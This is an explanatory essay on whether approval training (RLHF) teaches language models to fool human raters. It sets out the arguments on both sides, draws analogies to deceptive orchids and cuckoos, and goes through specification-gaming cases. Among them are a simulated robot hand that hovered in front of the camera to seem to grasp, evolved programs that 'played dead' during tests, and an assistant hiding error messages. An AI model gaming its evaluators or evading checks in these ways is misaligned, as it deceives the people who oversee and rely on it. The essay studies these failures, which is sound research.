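# How Deep Are the Exploits That Approval Training Finds in Human Evaluators?

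## How training on human approval works, and what is in dispute

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers usually build one in two broad stages. They first train it on an enormous body of human writing, after which it can continue almost any text in almost any style. They then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions in ways that people like. Much of this second stage is approval training, in which people compare or score the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The standard form of approval training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

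Human raters make mistakes. They may prefer an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with them, and the training process has no independent access to the truth to correct them. It therefore reinforces some of their mistakes along with their good judgment. The dispute is over how sophisticated the resulting exploits become. One view is that training will eventually find ways to fool people that work as well as anything a skilled manipulator could devise, although nobody asked for them. Another is that it mostly finds simple tricks like padding and flattery, because it explores only behaviour close to what the model already does.

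### From sampled answers to a changed policy

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For each prompt, the policy gives every possible response some probability. Before approval training begins, the policy is identical to the starting model, which learned from human writing. Developers then repeat a cycle of four steps.

1. Sampling. The developers take a prompt, say a request to explain why the sky is blue, and draw several responses from the policy. Sampling is random, so the responses differ. One runs long, one opens by complimenting the question, one gets the physics slightly wrong.
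2. Rating. A rater, meaning anyone whose judgment feeds the training, reads the responses and picks the better one, or clicks a thumbs up or down.
3. Fitting a reward model. Human judgments are slow and expensive, and training needs a great many scores, so the developers train a second model to predict what raters would prefer. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number.
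4. Updating. The policy produces fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a training method called a policy gradient shifts the policy towards the responses that scored above average.

Raters' errors enter at the third step. In the usual set-up, the developers fit the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses so that the gap between them gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

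Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers six times in ten. The reward model that best fits those choices scores the longer answer about 0.4 points higher. The fitting doesn't distinguish preferences based on accuracy from those based on length, so the policy gains about 0.4 points for the longer answer, and these count the same as points for accuracy.

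The fourth step can also be put in symbols. If $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$, and $\bar r$ is the average score, the update follows the average of

$$(r(y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

over the sampled responses. The second factor is the direction of change that makes $y$ more likely, and the first decides whether to move that way or the opposite way, and how far. A response that the policy never sampled contributes nothing to the sum. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the starting model.

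This cycle can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the policy finds text that the reward model overrates but that people would immediately dislike. Fresh human ratings fix this because raters mark the text down. In the second, the reward model predicts the raters' judgments accurately but the raters are wrong, so more ratings from the same people only confirm the error. Some training methods drop the reward model and adjust the policy directly on human comparisons, which removes the first kind of failure but not the second.

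### Annotators and users

"Rater" covers two groups, and a policy can exploit the weaknesses of one more than the other. Annotators are paid to judge outputs, usually against written guidelines. An annotator typically reads a prompt and two responses, picks one and moves on. The policy receives only the prompt, so it has no information about who the annotator is. The reward model also pools the judgments of many annotators. A trick that pleased one of them and irritated the rest would score badly, so training favors tricks that work on most of them.

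Users write their own prompts, which carry opinions, moods, signs of expertise and often a hint of the answer they hope for. When their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are used in training, an update can reinforce a habit that depends on these cues, such as agreeing more readily with people who sound invested in an idea. It is an open question whether a language model forms anything like a picture of the person behind a text. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites some evidence that models infer hidden traits of the people who wrote their training data, and notes that other researchers contest it. Simple tailoring, though, only requires the policy to respond differently to different wording. Users and annotators also overlap in practice, since annotators sometimes write their own prompts and hold a whole conversation before rating it.

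The time span over which a system is optimised also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a video recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift the user gradually. Approval training that scores one response at a time does not reward a scheme that produces results a month later. A developer who rewarded return visits instead could reinforce such schemes.

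### The argument that no intent is needed

A rater exploit is a feature of an output that raises a rater's approval without raising the quality that the rater is meant to judge. It is one case of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. The argument that approval training will produce exploits as effective as a manipulator's, with no manipulator anywhere, rests on four premises:

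1. Training favours whatever raises approval.
2. Raters make systematic errors.
3. Some exploits of those errors pay better than honest work.
4. The search is strong enough to reach them.

The mechanics above more or less establish the first claim. The best-known statement of the second is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The regularity matters because random errors would average out over thousands of ratings, whereas a reward model learns regular ones. Yudkowsky concludes that the best predictor of human answers must include the errors, and must therefore give higher scores to the cases that produce them.

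He also gives a version of the third premise. A system can earn a high reward either by doing what its operators want or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them, and the reward signal alone does not distinguish between these. Whether deception earns more depends on the task. A correct reply earns more when the question is easy and the rater can check the answer. But when the question is hard, a fluent invention that the rater has no time to look up may well earn more than an honest "I don't know." The premise therefore holds only for some tasks, and most firmly for those where answers are hardest to check.

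In the same list, Yudkowsky denies that training on an objective, however hard, creates an inner goal that matches it, so he is not claiming that approval training makes a model want approval. His example is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who do not explicitly pursue it. His claim about approval is that a system would kill its human raters if it perfectly learned and perfectly maximised their ratings. He also expects many problems to appear only at high levels of capability, so shallow exploits in present models would do little to change his view.

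Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) raises a related worry with an everyday example. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies on him and keep the ones that work, or build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that will sway him. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short period, but neither will help Bob work out *whether* he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to measure if he got that right. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, since it can try a huge number of strategies. The first contrast on his list is between "persuading me" and "helping me figure out what's true", and developers who train on approval measure the first in the hope of getting the second.

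Carroll and colleagues apply the point to RLHF itself, arguing that without constraints on behaviour, such training likely gives a system an incentive to win annotators' approval by any means possible, including manipulation. They give a modest example. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because an authoritative tone led annotators to approve wrong answers.

### The critics' reply

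Critics of the argument mostly accept the first two premises and partly accept the third, but they dispute the claim that the search is strong enough.

A policy gradient makes behaviour that earned reward in the past more likely, whereas an ideal maximiser would consider every possible response and choose the one with the highest score. Under a policy gradient, a behaviour therefore has to appear in the samples before training can strengthen it. A deception with five parts, each useless without the other four, earns no reward until the policy happens to produce all five together. The starting model further limits which behaviours appear, because it writes like the people whose text it learned from, and a penalty for drifting keeps the policy fairly close to it. A capable model can explain bribery to anyone who asks, but offering an annotator money in the middle of a news summary would be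 so unlike the text it learned from that training has almost no chance to reward it.

The second part of the reply is that reward strengthens whatever accompanies it, and good work accompanies approval too. A policy that tends to solve the problem and one that tends to please the rater can get much the same reward on the same prompts. Training a model for approval therefore does not show that the model aims at approval. Critics, including Yudkowsky, use human evolution to illustrate this, so the two sides agree on this narrow point.

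Christiano partly takes this side too. In the discussion beneath his essay, writing as paulfchristiano (2019), he considers a more drastic failure, in which AI systems tamper with the sensors that people use to check on them. He thinks most plausible routes to this failure pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption, which would earn low reward because a weaker AI could recognise them. He expects this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. The same reasoning applies to fooling raters. If raters catch clumsy deception, training pushes the policy away from deception before it can become skilful.

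Defenders of the argument answer that threats and bribes make a poor test because they would not work, since an annotator knows that the program cannot pay. The exploits that do work look like ordinary good answers. For example, the policy learns to repeat widespread false beliefs that raters share, and to supply plausible citations that raters have no time to check. Neither behavior takes the policy far from the starting model. Human writing is full of persuasion and manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues note that novels alone put examples of manipulation into the training data. A starting model trained on such writing is already close to many exploits, so even a weak search can find them.

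They also point out that if an exploit fools the raters, an experiment that measures quality by asking the same raters will not detect it. This disqualifies a good deal of reassuring data. Researchers can still test the question by using tasks with known answers, or by giving a second group of evaluators more time and better tools than the first group had.

The reply seems strong when applied to elaborate schemes whose parts work only in combination, but weak when applied to a plain falsehood that happens to please. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of exploit each side has in mind, and the phrase "as effective as a manipulator's" is too vague to settle it.

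### Five measures of depth

The depth of an exploit is better treated as a profile than as a single score. Five measures make it up:

- Tailoring to the rater: how far the exploit depends on facts about the particular person. Calling every poem wonderful involves none, while praising a poem for the very quality its author said she was unsure of involves a good deal.
- Concealment: how hard it is for the rater to notice that something other than quality is at work. Padding is there on the page for anyone to see, but an invented journal article looks just like a real one.
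- Number of coordinated parts: how many elements have to fit together for the exploit to work. A confident adverb is one part. A false claim, a made-up source and an example chosen to come out right make three.
- Survival under careful checking: whether the approval lasts once an evaluator has more time, expertise or tools. A wrong sum inside a fluent paragraph does not survive a calculator, whereas a faulty program that behaves correctly on every likely test may survive an hour's review.
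- Size of effect: how much approval the exploit buys at equal quality. One that wins 52 comparisons in 100 against an equally good answer barely matters, and one that wins 80 matters a lot.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct, is a natural measure of survival under checking. If this rate rises after approval training, evaluators have become easier to fool, whatever the cause.

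The five measures can diverge. For example, extra length might have a large effect on approval and score close to zero on the other four. That finding would support the argument's conclusion if "effective" refers only to the amount of approval, but it would also be the kind of shallow trick the critics predicted. The standard of comparison is deliberate manipulation, in which an agent aims to mislead someone and chooses its means by predicting that person's reactions, because a skilled human fraudster scores high on all five measures.

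### Goal, method and intent

Whether people intended an influence is a separate question from how they arrived at the means. *Refining persuasion experiments, from vaccines to voting* (Ravven, 2015) describes how Barack Obama's canvassing teams tested different persuasion scripts on millions of potential voters and donors during the 2012 presidential campaign, then used only the proven winners when they canvassed again. The goal was deliberate, but the scripts were chosen by blind selection, which keeps what scores well without representing why it scored well. People wrote the scripts, so some planning went in at the start, but a script could win through an appeal that nobody on the campaign had noticed.

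A developer can work the same way by rewarding a model for changed votes or donations and letting training determine how the model produces them. Such an experiment shows what blind selection can find, even though the researchers intended the model to persuade. In ordinary approval training, the developer wants helpful answers and doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but selection still determines the method. Conversely, a trained policy might itself work out what a rater will like and write accordingly. The method would then involve prediction even though no person chose it.

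Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A researcher can learn a lot using only incentive, covertness and harm, without settling whether "manipulation" is the right word when nobody, and perhaps nothing, intended it.

In their usage, an incentive exists if a behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training. One way to look for an incentive is to diagram the causal paths from the system's actions to its reward and check whether any passes through the person's beliefs. In approval training one does, because the reward is a person's judgment or a prediction of it. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. Influence that the person is aware of is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Harm is the hardest of the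 three to judge, because deciding which changes in a person's views are harmful soon becomes a political argument. It is much easier to judge on tasks with a known right answer, where the harm is that the rater accepted a wrong one.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They find no consensus on how to measure this. The formal definitions they review depend on what the system expects to happen and what it values, neither of which is open to inspection in a language model. An incentive does not establish intent either, because a system may fail to act on it due to limited data, too little training, low capacity, or getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Critics give much the same reasons for doubting that training searches strongly for exploits, and experiments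 can examine these reasons without any theory of machine minds.

The same paper warns that without intent, a definition built on the other three criteria would count a system that stumbled into covert, harmful behaviour once while trying things at random. But requiring the behaviour to be regular can rule out much of what the intent criterion was meant to rule out. A researcher can sample the starting model and the trained policy on the same prompts and count how often each shows the behaviour. If it is rare before training and routine afterwards, training strengthened it, and "accident" is no longer a good description. Some accounts of human manipulation don't require conscious intent either. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that it is enough to aim at a result and be reckless about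 how one gets it.

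## Deception produced by evolution: orchids and cuckoos

Biology has the best evidence that deception can work without anyone planning it. Some orchids get male insects to mate with their flowers, and young cuckoos get small birds to feed them as if they were a whole brood. The deceived animal is roughly like a rater. It judges by a few cues, and the plants and birds that score well on those cues leave more offspring.

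### Orchids that smell like female insects

According to Swissinfo's *Sex, lies and orchids*, about a third of the 30,000 known orchid species deceive their pollinators. Most falsely advertise food, but an estimated 1,000 imitate a mate. A male insect tries to copulate with the flower, packets of pollen stick to him, and he carries them to the next flower that deceives him. In the European genus *Ophrys*, the flower resembles a female bee in colour, shape and texture, but *Transcriptome and Proteome Data Reveal Candidate Genes for Pollinator Attraction* identifies scent as the key factor in attracting the right species and triggering mating behaviour.

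Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues (2000), in *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, worked out how the scent mimics a female bee's in an orchid that relies on males of one solitary species, *Andrena nigroaenea*. To find out which compounds the bees detect, they separated the scent with a gas chromatograph and exposed a male's antenna to the components in turn while an electrode recorded its responses. They also tested which compounds affected the males' behaviour. The ones that mattered were alkanes and alkenes, two common kinds of hydrocarbon. Female bees produce them too, and the pattern in which they occur makes the flower smell like a female.

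Australian orchids of the genus *Chiloglottis* attract wasps with much rarer compounds, the chiloglottones. *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation* describes two species that attract different wasps with the same chiloglottone and mostly grow in different areas. A close relative that looks almost identical uses a blend of two chiloglottones. The dark growth on the flower's lip is the main source of the scent, and *Conserved pigment pathways underpin the dark insectiform floral structures* describes it as also mimicking the look and feel of a female wasp.

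Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, looked for alkenes, the key ingredient of the *Ophrys* scent, in the flowers of 20 related species and found at least traces in 18. They conclude that the ancestors of *Ophrys* already made alkenes before any of them deceived bees, so the scent did not have to evolve from nothing.

The males do learn. Bees fly straight at the flowers of *Ophrys heldreichii* without inspecting them, but *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* reports that a bee that has just been deceived hovers in front of the flower and seems to study its markings, perhaps to avoid repeating the mistake. In the same study, honeybees learned to distinguish the markings of different plants, but not those of two flowers on the same plant. Florian Schiestl told Swissinfo that only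 five to ten per cent of the plants in a population of sexually deceptive orchids get pollinated. The plants can live for up to ten years, so they have several chances to be pollinated.

### Cuckoo eggs and cuckoo chicks

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other species. Soon after hatching, the chick pushes out the hosts' eggs or young, and the hosts then raise only the cuckoo. The cuckoo therefore has to avoid rejection by the same pair of birds twice, first as an egg and then as a chick.

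Many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports that great reed warblers rejected 13.6% of eggs that experimenters added from other nests of the same species, and reed warblers rejected 3.6%. When the experimenters painted the added eggs plain brown or blue, the rates rose to 92.9% and 61.8%. Cuckoos whose eggs look more like the hosts' own therefore lose fewer of them, and over many generations this has produced very close imitations.

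Hosts evolve defences too, and *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* describes two. Hosts can become better at spotting differences, or their own eggs can come to look less like the parasite's. The fork-tailed drongo, an African host, has the second defence. Cuckoos imitate its eggs closely, but the eggs vary from one female to another, so no cuckoo can match them all. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found that these individual "signatures" are an effective defence even against such close mimicry.

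A cuckoo chick needs as much food as four young reed warblers, but it has only one mouth to show the parents. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, first tested whether the chick's size was enough to get it that much food. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a young cuckoo, and the parents brought it much less food than they bring a cuckoo. The cuckoo gets more because it calls so rapidly. It makes about 5.6 calls a second, compared with about 3.6 for a whole brood of reed warblers, 1 for a blackbird or thrush chick, and 0.3 for a single reed warbler chick.

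The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the lone blackbird or thrush. When it played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the parents fed the chick as fast as they would have fed a cuckoo. To check that extra noise alone didn't cause this, the researchers also played calls to natural broods. A recording of one warbler chick made no difference, but recordings of a cuckoo or a brood raised the feeding rate. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) later explained in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* that warbler parents respond to open mouths as well as to calls, so the cuckoo's very rapid calling makes up for its single mouth.

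### Rating the two deceptions

Both deceptions are closely adapted to a particular species but hardly at all to individuals within it. An *Ophrys* flower usually attracts males of only one or very few insect species, and its scent works on those males generally. Female cuckoos might match individual hosts more closely by choosing nests whose eggs resemble their own. *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* argues that they do, but Wang and Liang (2023), in *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching*, reply that random laying explains the pattern.

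An exploit closely tailored to one victim may not work on another. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that cuckoo calls did not increase feeding by barn swallows, an uncommon host, and reduced feeding by males. The shiny cowbird, which uses many hosts, has a more general signal. In *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, each syllable of the chick's trembling call had the same effect as a complete call from a house wren chick, and the wrens brought more food in response to it than to the calls of their own species. Great tits, which have no history with such parasites, responded in much the same way. Training on the pooled judgments of many annotators should favour general exploits like the cowbird's.

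Evolution produces good concealment only where the victim checks. A cuckoo's egg may be very hard to tell from the hosts' own, but the chick is obviously out of place, filling a nest built for much smaller birds. Reed warblers tend to feed any chick they find in the nest, so a cuckoo chick gains little from looking like a warbler.

Both deceptions have several parts. The orchid uses scent, colour, shape and texture, while the cuckoo uses a matching egg, the removal of rivals, a rapid call and possibly a diversion. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, found that Oriental reed warblers left their nests more often when they heard a female cuckoo than a male cuckoo or a dove. One explanation is that the female's call imitates a sparrowhawk's, and sparrowhawks are a danger to adult warblers.

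These deceptions differ most in how well they survive careful checking. The orchid is less effective on a bee after one encounter, and an egg that passes in one drongo's nest may fail in the next. The cuckoo chick's begging call keeps working for the 17 to 20 days the chick stays in the nest. The call also has a very large effect, getting one chick as much food as four, whereas most deceptive orchids go unpollinated in a given season. A skilled human fraudster would be better than an orchid or a cuckoo at adjusting to one victim and changing the story when challenged, but on the other measures these deceptions are far from simple tricks.

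### Reasons that nobody has in mind

The reason a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest is that they would hatch into competitors for food, but the chick presumably doesn't know this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains why the behaviour exists, although neither the chick nor its ancestors ever represented it, and natural selection has no mind in which to represent anything. Dennett argues that selection still favours a trait for one effect and not for others. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they make a sound.

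One objection to the term is that a free-floating "rationale" seems to predict nothing beyond what a biologist's account of which chicks survived and why already predicts. The term is still useful because it helps prevent the mistake of inferring understanding from a close fit. The cuckoo's call fits the psychology of reed warblers so closely that it looks like the work of someone who had studied them. Similarly, a trained policy might invent sources mainly on topics that raters don't look up. That pattern would show that selection had occurred, but it wouldn't by itself be evidence that the policy contained any model of raters.

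### Mitchell's levels of deception

The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a scale in 1986 that separates these possibilities. Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, sets out its four levels, each more flexible than the last:

1. Fixed appearance. The organism always looks or acts the same way, and the victim's reactions change it only over generations, by affecting which deceivers reproduce. Plants that imitate female bees belong here.
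2. Triggered act. The organism has an inborn rule to do one thing when another happens. An anglerfish moves its lure when prey is present.
3. Learned trick. The animal repeats whatever has worked before. A dog that got more petting when its foot hurt may start to limp around people.
4. Planned deceit. The animal intends to give its victim a false belief, and adjusts its plan to what the victim has done and is doing.

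Mitchell later expanded the scale to six levels, one of which, just before intentional deceit, covers pretence and imaginative planning.

Selection alone can produce fixed appearances and triggered acts, and *Everybody Lies* extends the scale to bacteria, fungi and plants. A learned trick requires an animal that can learn, but the animal doesn't need any idea of what its victim believes. The chick of Horsfield's bronze cuckoo may come close to this level. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that the chicks normally hatch with calls like those of their usual host, the superb fairy-wren. It also reports that chicks moved to a thornbill's nest gradually changed their calls until they closely resembled a young thornbill's. Selection can produce planned deceit only if it first produces an animal that can plan, as it did with humans.

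Approval training is closest to the learned trick. Mitchell's rule for that level, to repeat what has brought a desired result in the past, nearly describes a policy gradient. Courtland also warns that such learning can look like planning. A monkey that mates only when a rival can't see may understand what the rival knows, or it may have been attacked whenever the rival could see. The same caution applies to a language model. Approval training doesn't require planned deceit, but the model could have acquired it from the human writing its starting model was trained on.

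### How far the analogy holds

Orchids and cuckoos evolved over far more generations than the hundreds or thousands of updates that a run of approval training might make. This weakens the analogy, but less than the difference in numbers suggests, because one update can do much more than one generation. A policy gradient moves the whole model towards higher scores, while mutations are random and selection acts on them only through which organisms survive and breed.

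A more serious difference is that the victims of cuckoos evolve defences. Cuckoo eggs became convincing because hosts kept rejecting the unconvincing ones. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* notes that the hosts of the best mimics are also the best at rejecting foreign eggs. In other pairings, according to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, the cuckoo's egg looks nothing like the host's, but the host accepts it anyway. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* describes tests with painted resin eggs between 1985 and 2012, which showed that the warblers' defences weakened as cuckoos became rarer.

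Within one training run, the raters and the reward model mostly stay the same, so there is no comparable pressure towards better deceptions. An exploit only has to fool the current raters, and it can keep earning reward for the rest of the run. This supports the critics' prediction of shallow exploits, at least at first. But developers respond between runs. If they teach raters to mark down crude tricks and then train against the new ratings, they create some of the pressure that host birds put on cuckoos. The biological pattern suggests that the most convincing exploits will appear where raters check carefully, but not quite carefully enough to catch them.

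Each of the cuckoo's tricks helps on its own, and so do small improvements to them, unlike the critics' example of a five-part deception that is useless until all five parts are present. Reed warblers reject plain eggs about 58 percentage points more often than near-perfect ones, and any step that closes part of that gap is likely to help the cuckoo. The cuckoo chick also gets all the extra food that faster calling brings, whereas a warbler chick would share it with its siblings. Approval training can work in the same stepwise way when a slightly more confident tone earns a slightly higher score and that score goes to the response that earned it, but not when the intermediate steps earn nothing, a condition that researchers have also studied in digital organisms.

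The source of variation matters at least as much. A mutation might change how much of one alkene a flower makes, but a starting model has learned from complete deceptions in human writing, so it can produce together the parts that evolution would have to assemble one by one. This strengthens the case for deep exploits. The orchids had a smaller version of this advantage because they started with traces of alkene. But the critics' point about the starting model still applies, and a strategy as foreign to human habits as a bee's scent is to a plant would be much harder to reach.

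A cuckoo chick can get food from its hosts only by deceiving them, since they gain nothing by raising it. A policy can often win approval without deception, because evaluators also approve of correct answers. Orchids are more like the policy in this respect, since they can reward their pollinators, and about two thirds of orchid species do not rely on deceit.

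## The robot hand that fooled its judges, and other exploits found by search algorithms

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human approval to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Later accounts cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) for this case, but that paper describes the training method and doesn't mention the hand. The description comes from OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

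### Training on two-second clips

The method was an early form of the RLHF cycle, applied to movements instead of text. The policy began by moving at random, and human judges compared pairs of short video clips of its behaviour. Rating and training ran at the same time, so the judges saw new clips as the behaviour changed.

The judges saw very little of what the policy did. In the paper's experiments, clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically answered each query in three to five seconds. One simulated robot learned to do backflips over about 70 hours of practice, using about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. The instructions for the robotics tasks told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness", but a judge who follows this rule will still give credit for a grasp they wrongly believe they saw.

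The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks penalise large torques, which are strong twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a video of the robot can't see torque directly.

The robot hand's judges lacked information about depth, since a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it on a flat screen. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate. The post does not report how many people judged the hand, how many comparisons they made or how often the trick worked.

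### Why hovering paid

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of judges who see only part of a scene. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the judge sees of it. The judge forms a belief $B$ about which sequences might lie behind that view, and rates the clip by the value they expect on average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

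Training then favours whatever has a high $G_{\text{obs}}$, whether or not $G$ is high too.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, and judges who see the hand covering the object think there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding it. A successful grasp and a hover look the same, so each scores 0.8. But grasping is difficult, and a policy that is still learning might visibly drop the object three times in ten, which would lower its average score to 0.56. Hovering is easy to do every time, so it would still average 0.8 even though it is worth 0.

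The trick was probably also easy to reach in small steps. To a judge, a hand that moves towards the object looks more promising than one that waves about, and a hand that covers the object looks better still. A firm grip, by contrast, requires several fingers to close in the right places. The set-up did not require the policy to represent a camera or a person watching through one.

Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general, assuming that each state of the world always produces the same view and that the judges supply unlimited comparisons. If the policy that scores best with these judges is not the best one, it must show at least one of two faults. The first is "deceptive inflation", in which the policy looks better than it is. The hovering hand is a clear case. Lang and colleagues give the example of a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation,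 so the user sees a clean screen and assumes that all went well. The second fault is "overjustification", in which the policy gives up some real value to make a good impression.

The formula also suggests two kinds of repair, changing what the judges see, as OpenAI did with the white lines, and changing what they believe. Judges who knew that the hand usually hovered would no longer assume an 80% chance of a grasp. According to Lang and colleagues, a perfect reasoner who knew the exact policy and how its world worked could rate it correctly without seeing anything, but real judges are far from having that knowledge or reasoning ability.

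More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped with the robot hand, because people were already judging new behaviour as it appeared, and they approved of it. Christiano and colleagues describe a different failure in the video game Pong, which arose when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program made these comparisons, preferring whichever clip earned more reward in the game, so no human judge was fooled. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long, repetitive volleys, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The researchers conclude that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

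### Exploits of scoring rules and simulators

The robot hand often appears alongside dozens of other cases of specification gaming, most of which involve no human judge. Many of the best-known cases are in two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about programs that copy candidate designs with random changes and let the more successful ones multiply. The other collection is a list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started in 2018. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses that list.

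One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The scoring rule was flawed because it rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which the arm could raise without stacking the block. Lifting the block into place was difficult, so the arm flipped it over instead and earned the reward.

Better rules can have faults too. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and fell headfirst so that the foot of the pole swung into the air. Their scores were almost ten times better than before, but anyone watching could see that they weren't jumping.

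In a third case the scoring rule was reasonable but the simulator had a bug. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A good landing puts little stress on the plane and the pilot. Almost immediately, the evolved programs got near-perfect scores by applying enormous forces. Numbers too large for the simulator to store rolled over to zero, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft counted as perfectly gentle.

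In the most sophisticated of these exploits, self-copying programs "played dead" during a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs he was studying from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, so the programs evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. The programs next evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying, but only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

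This exploit is conditional and well hidden, and a version of it survived the first fix. It resembles the contest between cuckoos and their hosts, in which better checks select for better deception. But Ofria's programs were evading an automatic test, and he noticed the problem because copying rates in the main population kept rising.

### Few of the famous cases involve a person

*Specification Gaming Examples* is a copy of Krakovna's list with 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Only the robot hand involves fooling a human evaluator. Four more entries, including the Pong volleys, exploit faults in reward models of the kind used in approval training. In another, from the Atari game *Hero*, the reward model rewarded shots that seemed likely to hit a spider but just missed. Most of the remaining entries exploit scoring rules, simulators, games or hardware.

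None of the 32 anecdotes Lehman and colleagues collected is about fooling a human judge either. The closest involves small wheeled robots that could signal to one another with a blue light. After some had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up next to poison.

One case in 62 doesn't show that people are hard to fool, because programs scored almost all the systems on the list and most had no human judge to exploit. The list also records only failures, and *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it, restricts it to clear hacks, so we can't use it to estimate how often training on human judgments goes wrong. It also omits exploits that nobody has noticed, which matters most when an exploit works by fooling the observer. Still, anyone who cites the whole list as evidence that approval training will produce systems that fool raters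 has only one directly relevant case.

The other cases are weaker evidence because programs and people make different mistakes. A program applies its rule exactly as written, even to cases its author never considered. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, which was given a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. A person reading the output would have rejected it immediately. When Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock structure, the results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert dismissed them as absurd.

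People have other weaknesses. They work quickly, fill in what they can't see and have trouble judging depth from a flat picture. A program that measured contact between the fingers and the object would have rejected the hovering hand, but someone would have had to think of that measurement in advance.

People caught many of the old exploits just by looking, but exploits from approval training may be harder to spot. Evolution did not select the old exploits for looking right. A pole-vaulting creature got the same score whether or not it resembled a jumper. Approval training removes behaviour that looks wrong to the judges, so any exploits that remain look right, at least at the level of attention the judges give them. The robot hand is the only entry on Krakovna's list that clearly passed this kind of filter.

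### How deep the robot hand's trick was

The robot hand's exploit scores well on only one of the five measures of depth, concealment. The judges saw what looked like success, and the image contained too little information about distance from the camera for them to tell otherwise.

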